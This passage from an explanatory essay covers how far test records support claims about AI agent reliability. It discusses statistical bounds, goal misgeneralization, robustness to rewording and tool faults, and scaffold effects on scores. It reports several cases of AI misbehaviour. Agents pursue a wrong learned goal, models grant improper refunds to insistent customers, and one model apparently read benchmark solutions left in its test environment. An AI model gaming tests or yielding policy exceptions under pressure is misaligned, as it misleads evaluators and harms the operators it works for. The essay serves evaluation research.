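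If all 1,000 runs succeed, the simple upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. Counting them as 182 independent runs raises it to about 1.6 percent, though the exact value depends on how failures cluster. Because the results don't vary, the airline also can't estimate $\rho$ from them, so it has to assume a value or take one from earlier agents.

This discount doesn't apply if the airline cares only about those same 100 tasks. The average failure rate across them is then below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. But one task could still fail much more often than the average, because ten runs of a single task without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent on it.

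Runs can also depend on each other for reasons unrelated to the task. One server fault can invalidate a whole evening of tests. In AISI's July incident, some agents used accounts left behind by an earlier run, so bad behaviour in one run made it more likely in later ones.

### Reliability that testing cannot reach

Engineers faced the same problem when software began to control aircraft. The target in aviation is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software, or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

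Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and examined apparent ways around the problem. One is to have several teams write the program independently, so that the system fails only when all the versions do. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million runs. If half of each version's failures are shared, both fail together once in 2,000 runs. Experiments had found that separately written programs do share failures, and showing that a particular pair does not would take as much testing as the original problem requires. The same difficulty applies to agents that check each other's work, which, as Rabanser and colleagues note, often share training data and make the same mistakes.

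Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. They asked what someone should believe after seeing a system run without failing. In a simple version of their argument, the observer begins by considering every failure rate equally likely. After $n$ clean runs, the probability that the next $m$ are also clean is

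$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 2,995 runs without a failure, the chance of another 2,995 is only about one half, and the chance of a million more is 0.3 percent. Someone who already has good reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but those reasons must come from outside the test record, such as from an analysis of how the system works.

An airline's refund desk doesn't need the reliability of flight controls, and the airline may be able to do 3,000 or even 300,000 test runs. But besides many runs, the classical theory requires a clear definition of failure, fixed operating conditions and a known operational profile, which is the mix of situations the system will meet and how often each occurs. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these is yet well defined for agents, which may encounter web pages, tools and requests that nobody listed in advance. If the airline's 2,995 clean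 runs all involve patient customers with simple bookings, the bound of 1 in 1,000 applies only to such customers and bookings.

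## Why success on tested cases leaves the policy undetermined

An agent can pass 2,995 test runs in a row and still mishandle the first booking of a kind those runs didn't include. Tests are direct evidence only of what the agent does in the situations that arise in them. Two agents may behave identically in those situations, and so earn identical records, but behave quite differently in others.

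### What tests can reveal about a policy

In the technical sense, a policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent's situation determines its next action. The airline's written refund policy is something else, a text that forms part of the agent's situation. Let $h$ be everything the agent has received and done so far in a run. The policy $\pi$ then gives each possible next action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid h)$, and the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is

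$$P(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is what the agent receives next, such as a tool's output or the customer's reply. Only the factors $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ depend on the agent. If two policies give the same probabilities in every situation that can arise in the tests, any set of test results is equally likely under both. No analysis of the results can tell the policies apart, and neither can more runs of the same tests.

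Strictly speaking, almost every real customer creates a new situation, because $h$ includes her exact words. Evaluators therefore group situations into kinds and assume that the agent treats all situations of one kind alike. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that new wording can change a model's behaviour even when the task stays the same, so this assumption may fail. Even if it holds, success on the tested cases still leaves the policy undetermined.

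### 4,096 rules with the same perfect record

Suppose the airline adds a sentence to its written policy, promising a full refund for any flight that it moves by more than three hours. Five facts about a booking could then affect the agent's decision:

- Is the fare refundable?
- Did the airline cancel the flight?
- Did the customer buy the ticket in the last 24 hours?
- Did the airline move the flight by more than three hours?
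- Did the customer book through a travel website?

Five yes-or-no facts make $2^5 = 32$ kinds of case. A deterministic refund rule gives one answer, refund or refuse, for each kind, so there are $2^{32}$ possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. The written policy doesn't mention travel websites, but an agent's rule could still depend on them.

The airline tests 20 of the 32 kinds, and the agent passes them all. The tests cover all 16 kinds in which the airline did not move the flight. They also cover four in which it moved the flight, later cancelled it, and had sold the ticket directly. This fixes the agent's answer for 20 kinds and leaves 12 open, so

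$$2^{12} = 4{,}096$$

rules still fit the record. Running each test a thousand times removes none of them, because a deterministic rule that gives the right answer once will give it every time. If the agent is partly random, those 20,000 runs will show how often it succeeds on each tested kind, but its success rate on the other 12 could still be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

Two of the 4,096 rules are easy to describe. The full rule grants a refund if the fare is refundable, the airline cancelled the flight, the customer bought the ticket in the last 24 hours, or the airline moved the flight. The short rule is the same but ignores moved flights. Both pass every test because the four tests with a moved flight also include a cancellation, which is enough for a refund under either rule.

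Suppose the airline had moved Ms Okafor's Sunday flight from the morning to the evening instead of cancelling it. Her fare is non-refundable and she bought the ticket weeks ago. An agent following the full rule would refund her $180, and one following the short rule would refuse. The 20,000 runs don't show whether she would get the refund, although the airline could truthfully report that its tests included schedule changes.

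Real bookings differ in far more than five ways, and each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of kinds of booking. Twenty such facts give 1,048,576 kinds, so an airline that tested 20,000 of them would leave more than a million untested.

### What the record does support

The airline can still draw a useful conclusion if its tests are random draws from the cases it will meet. After 2,995 such draws without a failure, the bound of 1 in 1,000 covers every kind of booking, including kinds that never came up. If the agent mishandled more than 0.1 percent of bookings, at least one failure would probably have appeared in the tests. The agent's rule for rare bookings remains unknown, but mistakes on them affect few customers as long as those bookings stay rare.

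Tests are seldom random draws from future cases, though. Suppose the agent succeeds at a rate $s$ on the tested mix of cases, and a share $e$ of future cases lies outside it. If the agent succeeds at an unknown rate $u$ on those, its overall success rate is

$$(1-e)s + eu$$

Since $u$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies between $(1-e)s$ and $(1-e)s + e$. With $s = 0.99$ and $e = 0.1$, the limits are

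$$0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.891 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.891 + 0.1 = 0.991$$

Among 1,000 customers, the airline could have anywhere from 9 to 109 failures. The gap between the limits is always $e$, no matter how many times the airline repeats its old tests.

A few tests from the untested tenth help much more. If the airline draws 100 of those cases at random and the agent passes 95, the 95 percent confidence interval for $u$ is about 0.89 to 0.98. The overall success rate is then between about 98.0 and 98.9 percent, if we treat $s$ as known. The airline could also send unfamiliar bookings to staff, but it would need a dependable way to recognize them.

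### When the mix of cases changes

Zhao defines a system's operational profile, or mix of cases, as the probability distribution of the demands on it and of the relevant operating conditions. If kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of cases and the agent fails on it at a rate $q_i$, the overall failure rate is the weighted average

$$Q = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

The failure rate can therefore change while the agent stays the same. Suppose the airline's agent follows the short rule and makes no other mistakes. In an ordinary year, 1 percent of customers have a moved flight that only the full rule would refund, so the agent succeeds 99 percent of the time. In a month of storms, 30 percent of customers have such a flight, and the success rate drops to 70 percent. A long record of real use would not have protected the airline, because the record came from a year when far fewer customers had such flights.

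Zhao argues from a study of nine large IBM software products that counting faults is a poor way to measure reliability. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. But how often a fault causes failures depends on how the software is used, and the agent's fault with moved flights will cause more of them if the weather changes and more flights are moved.

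*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) calculates how much the evidence from failure-free tests can weaken when a system faces a different mix of situations in use. The paper concerns systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. At the British power station Sizewell B, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 emergencies. Such a claim assumes that the tests have the same mix of emergencies as real operation.

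In their numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand. If real demands have the same mix, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. But the rarest class had only six tests, and six passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 percent on it. If its share of demands then rises from 0.2 to 10.2 percent, the bound becomes

$$0.102 \times \left(1 - 0.05^{1/6}\right) \approx 0.040$$

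or 40 in 1,000. The system still has not failed once, but the guarantee is 40 times weaker. Adding 300 tests of the rare class in advance would have kept the bound to a little over 2 in 1,000 for any shift of this size, and adding 300 for every class would have kept it at 1 in 1,000.

For ordinary software, there is sometimes another way to adapt an old result to new usage. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, recalculates a reliability bound from the change in how often each segment of the program runs. This method has no obvious equivalent for language models, because requests of every kind pass through much the same network.

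Finding an agent's profile is difficult. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that the profile is known, and simulates one by weighting four benchmarks in proportion to their size. But a benchmark's size is the number of questions it contains, which may have little to do with how often users ask them. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) instead estimates the profile from a log of past use and reports a range that narrows as the log grows. This is better, but a log can't show how customers will behave after they learn which requests the agent grants. If one of them posts a successful trick online, a request that was rare last month could become common.

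Many benchmarks aren't designed to match any profile. Zhao compares benchmarks made of difficult, hand-picked tasks to debugging, which looks for failures, rather than to acceptance testing, which estimates how often failures will occur in use. Difficult tasks can serve both purposes if evaluators know how common each kind of task is in use and reweight the results accordingly.

### Models with equal scores and different faults

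The 4,096 rules are logical possibilities, and training might never produce most of them. But experiments have shown that ordinary training does produce models that agree on a test and differ elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that were not used in training.

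They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. They did the same with 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, at the last stage of its training. They then tested all the copies on ordinary photographs and on altered ones. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points:

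| Images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |

The copies of each model had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

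Identically trained copies had different weaknesses on altered images, which shows that the data and the training method left part of the models' behaviour to chance. The altered images differed from the training photographs, which would explain a lower average, but that difference alone should have given every copy the same weaknesses.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same with BERT, an early language model. They trained five copies and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions agreed well with human judgements. The team then had each version rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The difference between the two ratings correlated with the real share of women in each profession, at 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others. A version could therefore do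 the task well without relying heavily on gender stereotypes, but nobody could tell from its accuracy score whether it did.

These results come from old classifiers, so we can't use them to estimate how much two of today's agents would differ. But they give the airline a reason to repeat its tests on unusual bookings whenever the developer retrains the model, even if the new version has the same overall score.

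### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent in an unfamiliar situation can carry on skilfully towards the wrong result, whereas a classifier given unfamiliar images usually makes mistakes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralization and distinguishes it from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

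Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to get there reliably, which fits both "go to the coin" and "go to the right". The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

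The training reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. Every success in training was therefore real, so this was not reward hacking, and a stricter grader would not have helped.

A score alone might not have exposed the problem. In a later experiment with the same game, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a simple baseline agent got the randomly placed coin 55.5 percent of the time. An agent trained with the coin at the end got it only 3.63 percentage points more often, and the paper suggests that this advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59 percent success rate could easily have concluded that the agent was trying to get the coin but wasn't very good at it.

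In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Neither choice was obviously right, because nothing in the agent's training had determined whether colour or shape mattered. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, apparently following colour.

More varied training helps if it separates the intended goal from the alternatives. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates the choice of levels by training agents on those where they fall furthest short of the best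 possible result. These tend to be levels where pursuing the wrong goal leads to poor results. The method reduced the problem, though again in reinforcement learning and not in agents built on language models.

Language models can show a similar pattern. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Gopher, an early DeepMind model, had learned to ask for missing values before evaluating an expression. It asked a redundant question even when nothing was missing. For current agents, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that training on feedback may reward work that only appears correct, and that a small error in the learned goal could affect many actions over a long run. This argument identifies a risk but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

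Developers should respond differently to an agent that lacks skill than to one that has the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent that predicts the effects of its actions more accurately should make fewer incompetent mistakes, but will also pursue a wrong goal more effectively if it has one.

### Stable outcomes, stable policies and capabilities

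A record of success might support three different claims about the airline's agent, and a perfect record is compatible with each of them being false:

| Claim | Meaning | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Stable outcome | Bookings like those in the tests will keep ending in the goal state | The tools or the mix of bookings change |
| Stable policy | The agent acts the same way whenever it is in the same situation | It skips the identity check in half the runs, with the same end state |
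| General capability | The agent can apply the refund policy to the whole range of bookings | It follows the short rule |

Repeated successes directly support the claim that the outcome is stable, within the limits set by sampling error and the operational profile. The airline also needs the logs to show that the policy is stable, because different actions can leave the database in the same state. Even then, the logs only show how the agent acts in tested situations.

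A claim of general capability concerns what a mind or machine can do, beyond what it does on one occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, a system's underlying knowledge, and performance, how it behaves when someone tests that knowledge. For example, infants stare longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests that they expect objects to fall, so they may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands. Firestone is mostly concerned with failures that hide competence, as when a broken tool makes a good agent fail. He treats the reverse, where systems perform the same for different underlying reasons, as the more familiar problem.

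Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate that problem with a man named Kevin, who correctly separates Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorized the answers for these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by condition, which works only because the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. In either case he succeeds reliably without being able to detect forgeries.

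They propose that a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". By trying they mean only that doing the task is the best explanation of the model's output, and they suggest a behavioural test for this. The output should change when a relevant detail of the input changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant detail does. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", the evaluator can change 23 to 24 and, separately, replace "+" with "plus" in the original question. A model that is adding will answer 58 to the altered sum and 57 to the reworded one.

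The airline can apply the same test to refunds. The agent's decision should stay the same if the request is worded more politely, but it should change if a non-refundable flight is moved by six hours. An agent that follows the short rule fails the second check. But the method works only if someone thinks of the right change. Harding and Sharadin also acknowledge that no amount of behavioural evidence settles which explanation is best.

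Their definition also covers abilities limited to one setting. If Kevin has memorized every vase he will see at work, he counts as able to detect forgeries there. Likewise, an agent with the short rule is good enough for an airline that never moves its flights. The definition is too weak for the airline in another respect, because a model has the capability if it succeeds under some conditions, such as with a carefully designed prompt, even if it fails with the airline's own prompt.

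A single average can hide all of this, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test cases. Reporting results for each group would show that nobody had tested the agent on moved flights, though not how it handles them.

### Why success is still evidence

Most of the 4,096 rules are absurd. One of them follows the full rule except on moved flights booked through a travel website, which it refunds only if the fare is non-refundable. A language model given the airline's written policy and trained on a vast amount of text about refunds and rules is very unlikely to behave like that. It would also be strange to treat every rule as equally likely, because passing all the tests would then leave the agent's chance of handling an untested kind of case correctly at 50 percent, the same as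 before.

A more reasonable starting point gives some rules more weight than others. Suppose the airline initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its agent follows the full rule and a 10 percent chance that it follows the short rule, and spreads the other 40 percent evenly over all $2^{32}$ rules. The chance that the agent would handle Ms Okafor's moved flight correctly is then 70 percent. The full rule contributes 50 percent, and the evenly spread 40 percent contributes 20, because half of all the rules handle her case correctly.

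Only one arbitrary rule in $2^{20}$, or about a million, passes all 20 kinds of test. After the agent passes, the arbitrary rules have almost no weight left, and the probability of the full rule is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.1} \approx 83\%$$

The airline is right to be more confident, since the chance of a correct refund has risen from 70 to 83 percent. But repeating the tests cannot raise it further, because both rules fit every result. The full rule is still five times as likely as the short one, which is the ratio the airline assumed before testing.

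The extra assumption is therefore that most of the policies that training is likely to produce and that pass the tests also behave correctly in the untested cases. A general preference for simple rules doesn't justify this assumption, because the short rule is simpler than the full one. Langosco and colleagues likewise expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal partly because these are often easier to learn. The airline's agent can read the sentence about moved flights, whereas the agent in CoinRun learned its goal only from rewards. That is a good reason to favour the full rule, but it depends on what people know about how well such models follow written instructions, not on the 20 passed tests.

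Abilities also tend to go together. BiT was better than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and much better on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues cite other work in which larger models trained on more data improved on both standard tests and stress tests. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) found that tests of particular skills helped predict how accurately models would judge the sentiment of texts from new domains, although doing better on a skill sometimes went with lower accuracy. So if one agent scores far higher than another, it is reasonable to expect it to do better on unfamiliar bookings too.

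Such correlations describe averages over many models and cases. They apply to a new agent only if it resembles the models studied and the new cases resemble the old ones. They are least useful for choosing between agents with similar scores, as the copies of ResNet-50 illustrate. A better average on unfamiliar bookings also doesn't imply a correct decision on moved flights. The airline can check that decision by testing a booking on which the full rule and the short rule disagree. The 20,000 successful runs had not made the short rule any less likely relative to the full one, but the airline can discard it if the agent refunds Ms Okafor's moved flight.

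## How success rates change when conditions change

An agent may also fail on a familiar kind of case because the conditions around the task have changed. Ms Okafor might write in abbreviations, the payment tool might time out, or the airline might move its agent to new software. To measure the effect of such a change, evaluators rerun the agent on the same task with one condition changed.

Rabanser and colleagues summarize the result as a robustness ratio:

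$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

Here $\text{Acc}_0$ is the success rate under the original conditions, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}$ is the rate after the change. An agent whose success rate drops from 80 to 72 percent has a ratio of 0.90.

A drop from 80 to 60 percent and a drop from 20 to 15 percent both give a ratio of 0.75, although the agent fails 20 more of the airline's customers in every 100 in the first case and 5 more in the second. An agent that fails ten tasks it used to complete and completes ten it used to fail gets a ratio of 1. The cap at 1 also biases the ratio downwards. Suppose wording makes no difference to an agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time, and an evaluator makes 130 independent runs with each of two wordings. The second score will be higher than the first about half the time by chance, but the cap reduces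 those ratios to 1 and leaves the lower ones unchanged, so the average is about 0.96. A ratio slightly below 1 is therefore little evidence that an agent is sensitive to the change.

### Rewording the request

Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One paraphrase of a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower ended "latest census pls". In the customer service tasks, the simulated customer continued to write in this style in later messages.

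Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does less damage in a booking system because few sequences of tool calls are valid there. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead to an entirely different web search.

The paraphrases may be another reason. GPT-4o was told to keep every detail, but if it occasionally dropped one, an agent answering a GAIA question couldn't ask for it as a customer service agent could. Some of the drop on GAIA might therefore come from missing information rather than sensitivity to wording.

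An agent's success rate sometimes stays the same when its instructions contain less detail. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) compares detailed and concise instructions for 169 tasks that agents carry out through a graphical interface. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of 11 models with both kinds of instructions, completing 108 tasks (63.9 percent) each time, though not necessarily the same 108. It also had the lowest reported score for recovering from its own mistakes, so it might do worse under a change that causes more of them.

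### When tools fail

In another experiment, Rabanser and colleagues gave each tool call a 20 percent chance of a fault, most often a timeout or a server error. Most models had ratios close to 1 on the airline tasks and high ratios on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models cope with real technical failures but remain vulnerable to rewording.

The agents may have met fewer faults than the 20 percent suggests. In the study's published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault then retries the call itself, up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30, 50 and 70 percent. The agent receives an error only if all three retries fail, which happens on a given call with probability

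$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

An agent that makes ten calls would then encounter at least one error in about 19 percent of runs, compared with 89 percent if every fault reached it. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, the high ratios are weak evidence that the models handle faults well. Real systems also often retry failed calls automatically, but much of their success then comes from the software around the model.

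*AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reports that rejecting 10 percent of tool calls at random noticeably lowered performance at every task length and difficulty, and that rejecting 30 percent lowered it further.

How much a fault costs depends on what the agent does next. Suppose a task needs ten successful calls. One agent gives up at the first failure, and another tries each failed call once more:

| Share of calls that fail | Tasks completed without retrying | Tasks completed with one retry |
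|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 90% |
| 30% | 3% | 39% |

Some agents give up when a tool call fails. In a case from *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a user asked for a bank balance and the tool timed out. The model treated the timeout as final and asked the user for the details again, when it could have repeated the call.

But retrying can also do harm. If the airline's payment tool times out after sending a refund, a second call pays Ms Okafor twice. The agent should repeat a failed lookup, but if a payment call times out, it should first check whether the refund went through. A test in which the agent only looks up information would reward retrying without revealing this mistake.

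### Changed tools and corrupted results

Companies also update the tools their agents use. Rabanser and colleagues imitated this by changing names and formats, so that `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and a departure at 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. These changes had little effect on most models. Rabanser and colleagues didn't test a reorganized database, a new version of a tool or a redesigned web page, and they acknowledge that such changes need testing too.

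Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, altered four parts of a tool call separately. They tested seven models on 15,456 short tasks, each built around a single call:

| What changed | Examples | Success rates across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | Obscure names, overlapping descriptions | 86–97% |
| The user's request | Indirect, incomplete or contradictory wording | 70–81% |
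| The result the tool returned | Missing, outdated or conflicting information | 32–57% |
| The running of the tool | Timeouts, denied permissions | 62–75% |

Corrupted results lowered success rates the most. For example, an airline agent might look up Ms Okafor's booking and get two records, one from before the airline cancelled her flight. Unlike a timeout, which produces an error message, an outdated record can look like a normal answer.

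The lower success rate with faults is consistent with the ratios near 1 that Rabanser and colleagues found, because the two teams defined success differently. In the tasks with faults, Zheng and colleagues also required the model to identify the type of failure and judge whether a retry made sense, so a model could finish the job and still fail their test. Zheng and colleagues' changes to the request were also more severe than paraphrases, because some removed information or introduced a contradiction.

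Rewording a tool's description can affect whether an agent uses the tool, even if the meaning stays the same. In a case described in *AgentRobustBench*, a model judged a tool for listing an organization's members unsuitable after its description changed, and never called it. People who checked the new description agreed that it meant the same thing.

An agent can also fail because the change to the test was flawed. In another case, the benchmark added a tool with an abbreviated name, `cou_info.cap`, and made it the new correct answer. The model chose a tool whose name matched the word "capital" in the user's request, and the benchmark counted this as a failure. It is debatable whether this failure reflects a less capable agent or a less reasonable answer key.

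### Whose capability the score measures

Changing the scaffold can also change a model's score substantially. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes the chart behind these figures, in which scores range from about 55 to 72 percent across three scaffolds. These differences are larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

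The effect can be much larger. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores that the ARC Prize Foundation published on the same day for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the text available to it at each step. The 37-point difference came from the harness rather than from an improvement in the model, but someone who can use those features will get more from the model than the lower score suggests.

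Evaluators can give every model the same scaffold or use the best one available for each. The Center for AI Safety runs every model on its dashboard in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold adequate for comparing models, but thinks that measuring the limits of what AI can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. When developers adapt the scaffold to each model, they may end up tuning it to the test.

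A shared scaffold is not necessarily neutral, either. Suppose the score of model $m$ in scaffold $c$ is

$$s_{mc} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_c + \gamma_{mc}$$

where $\mu$ is an overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the model's contribution, $\beta_c$ is the scaffold's, and $\gamma_{mc}$ reflects how well the two fit together. Comparing models 1 and 2 in one scaffold gives

$$s_{1c} - s_{2c} = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) + (\gamma_{1c} - \gamma_{2c})$$

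Testing models in the same scaffold controls for the scaffold's general quality, but not for how well it suits each model. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that developers' later training can make their models do worse in open-source scaffolds, presumably because the models have adapted to different tools. A model that trails by five points in Terminus-2 could therefore lead in its developer's own product.

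The service that runs a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6, an open model, on the science questions of the GPQA-Diamond benchmark through 15 providers. According to The Decoder, the model scored around 80 percent through some providers and below 40 percent through others. Part of the difference came from refused requests and cut-off answers, which Epoch AI counted as failures in this experiment but normally eliminates before publishing a score. On customer service tasks, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point gap between its own interface and the standard one.

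Epoch AI also found that changing the prompt and temperature settings made little difference to how OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored on GPQA-Diamond. Scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent across the different settings, and repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much. The model was answering multiple-choice questions without tools, unlike a coding agent.

Evaluators also change their own setups. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so a higher score after that month may not mean a better model. The relevant score for the airline is one measured with the model, scaffold, provider, tools and limits it plans to use.

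### What the user tells the agent

The user controls some of these conditions. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) varied five of them together on four scientific tasks. One task was to estimate how far the light from distant galaxies had shifted towards red, using images and a published specialist model. The agent received one of four levels of information: nothing extra, the name of the right specialist model, instructions for running it, or a complete recipe for the task. The team also varied the time limit, the size of the language model, the handling of its reasoning and how firmly the prompt asked it to check its work. This gave 432 combinations per task.

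On the three tasks where the specialist model beat the language model working alone, they measured how much of the difference the agent closed:

$$G = \frac{S-B}{R-B}$$

where $S$ is the agent's score, $B$ the language model's own score and $R$ the specialist's. A value of 0 means that the agent added nothing, and 1 means that it matched the specialist.

Information had the largest effect on success rates, ahead of the time limit and the size of the model. More time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Researchers who varied only the time limit and gave the agent no information might have wrongly concluded that time hardly matters.

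The ranking depends on the ranges that Wiedmann and colleagues chose. They made a large change in information, from none to a complete recipe, but varied the time limit only from 5 to 20 minutes and took all three models from the Qwen3.5 family. A much stronger model might need the recipe less. About 54 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration, so an evaluator who runs each setting once could easily mistake luck for an effect.

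Giving the agent a dedicated verification tool substantially changed how it checked its work, while asking it to verify its answer had little effect. This suggests that, for the refund desk, a tool that compares a proposed refund with the booking may work better than a prompt instruction to be careful, though the study did not involve refunds.

### Customers who push back

A customer's persistence can also change the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 sound airline tasks in which the simulated customer had instructions to press for an exception to the policy. They used a model to find conversations where the agent granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break the policy under this pressure.

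Two agents with the same pass^5 score can respond differently when conditions change, because pass^5 treats all failures alike. An agent that books the wrong flight and one that gives an insistent customer a free upgrade both fail the task. They may score the same on a test with a fixed number of insistent customers, but adding more of these customers would lower the second agent's score more.

Suppose one agent gives in to 10 percent of customers who push for improper concessions, and another gives in to 40 percent. If the share of customers who push rises from 1 to 30 percent, the first agent's improper concessions rise from 1 to 30 per 1,000 customers, and the second's rise from 4 to 120.

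Kirgis and colleagues did not run the same tasks with customers who accept the first refusal, so their results don't show how much the pressure lowered success. Both models are also old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current agents respond. An evaluator could isolate the effect of pressure by giving two simulated customers the same forbidden request and telling only one of them to keep arguing. The result would still depend on which model plays the customer, a choice that Epoch AI warns can have a sizable effect on the score. A model may also give up sooner than a person who stands to lose $210.

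### Old tasks and new ones

Models may do better on old tasks because they were trained on the answers, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Comparing old tasks with newly written ones can test for this, but only if the two sets are equally difficult.

The move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro doesn't meet this condition. Early scores on Pro were far lower, but CAIS describes Pro as harder, and its tasks cover four programming languages, while Verified's all use Python. Some of the gap could come from memorized answers, but these scores can't show how much.

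A reference group that has seen neither set of tasks can help separate the two explanations. It could consist of programmers new to the projects or of a model trained before either set appeared. Suppose a recent model scores 80 percent on the old tasks and 60 percent on the new ones, while the reference group scores 50 and 40 percent. The estimated benefit from having seen the old tasks is

$$(80 - 60) - (50 - 40) = 10$$

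percentage points. The other ten points of the model's drop are what we would expect from harder tasks, if the extra difficulty costs the model and the reference group equally. That assumption may fail when their abilities are very different.

New tasks don't stop an agent from looking up the answer if it is in the environment. The Decoder describes IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model that outscored much larger models on SWE-bench. A developer found that the test environment apparently contained each project's full history, including later changes, and that the model had read the solutions there. A task based on a newly collected bug would have had the same flaw if the history already included the fix.

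Evaluators can also alter old tasks. If an agent has memorized that Ms Okafor should receive $180, changing the fare to $165 will reveal that. An altered task is a weaker test than a new one, because an agent that has memorized a general solution can adapt it to a new number.

### Several changes at once

With real customers, several conditions change at once. Someone may write in fragments, lose patience and ask for an exception while a tool returns old records. Zheng and colleagues combined pairs of changes and found that the results for each change alone did not reliably predict the success rate for both together.

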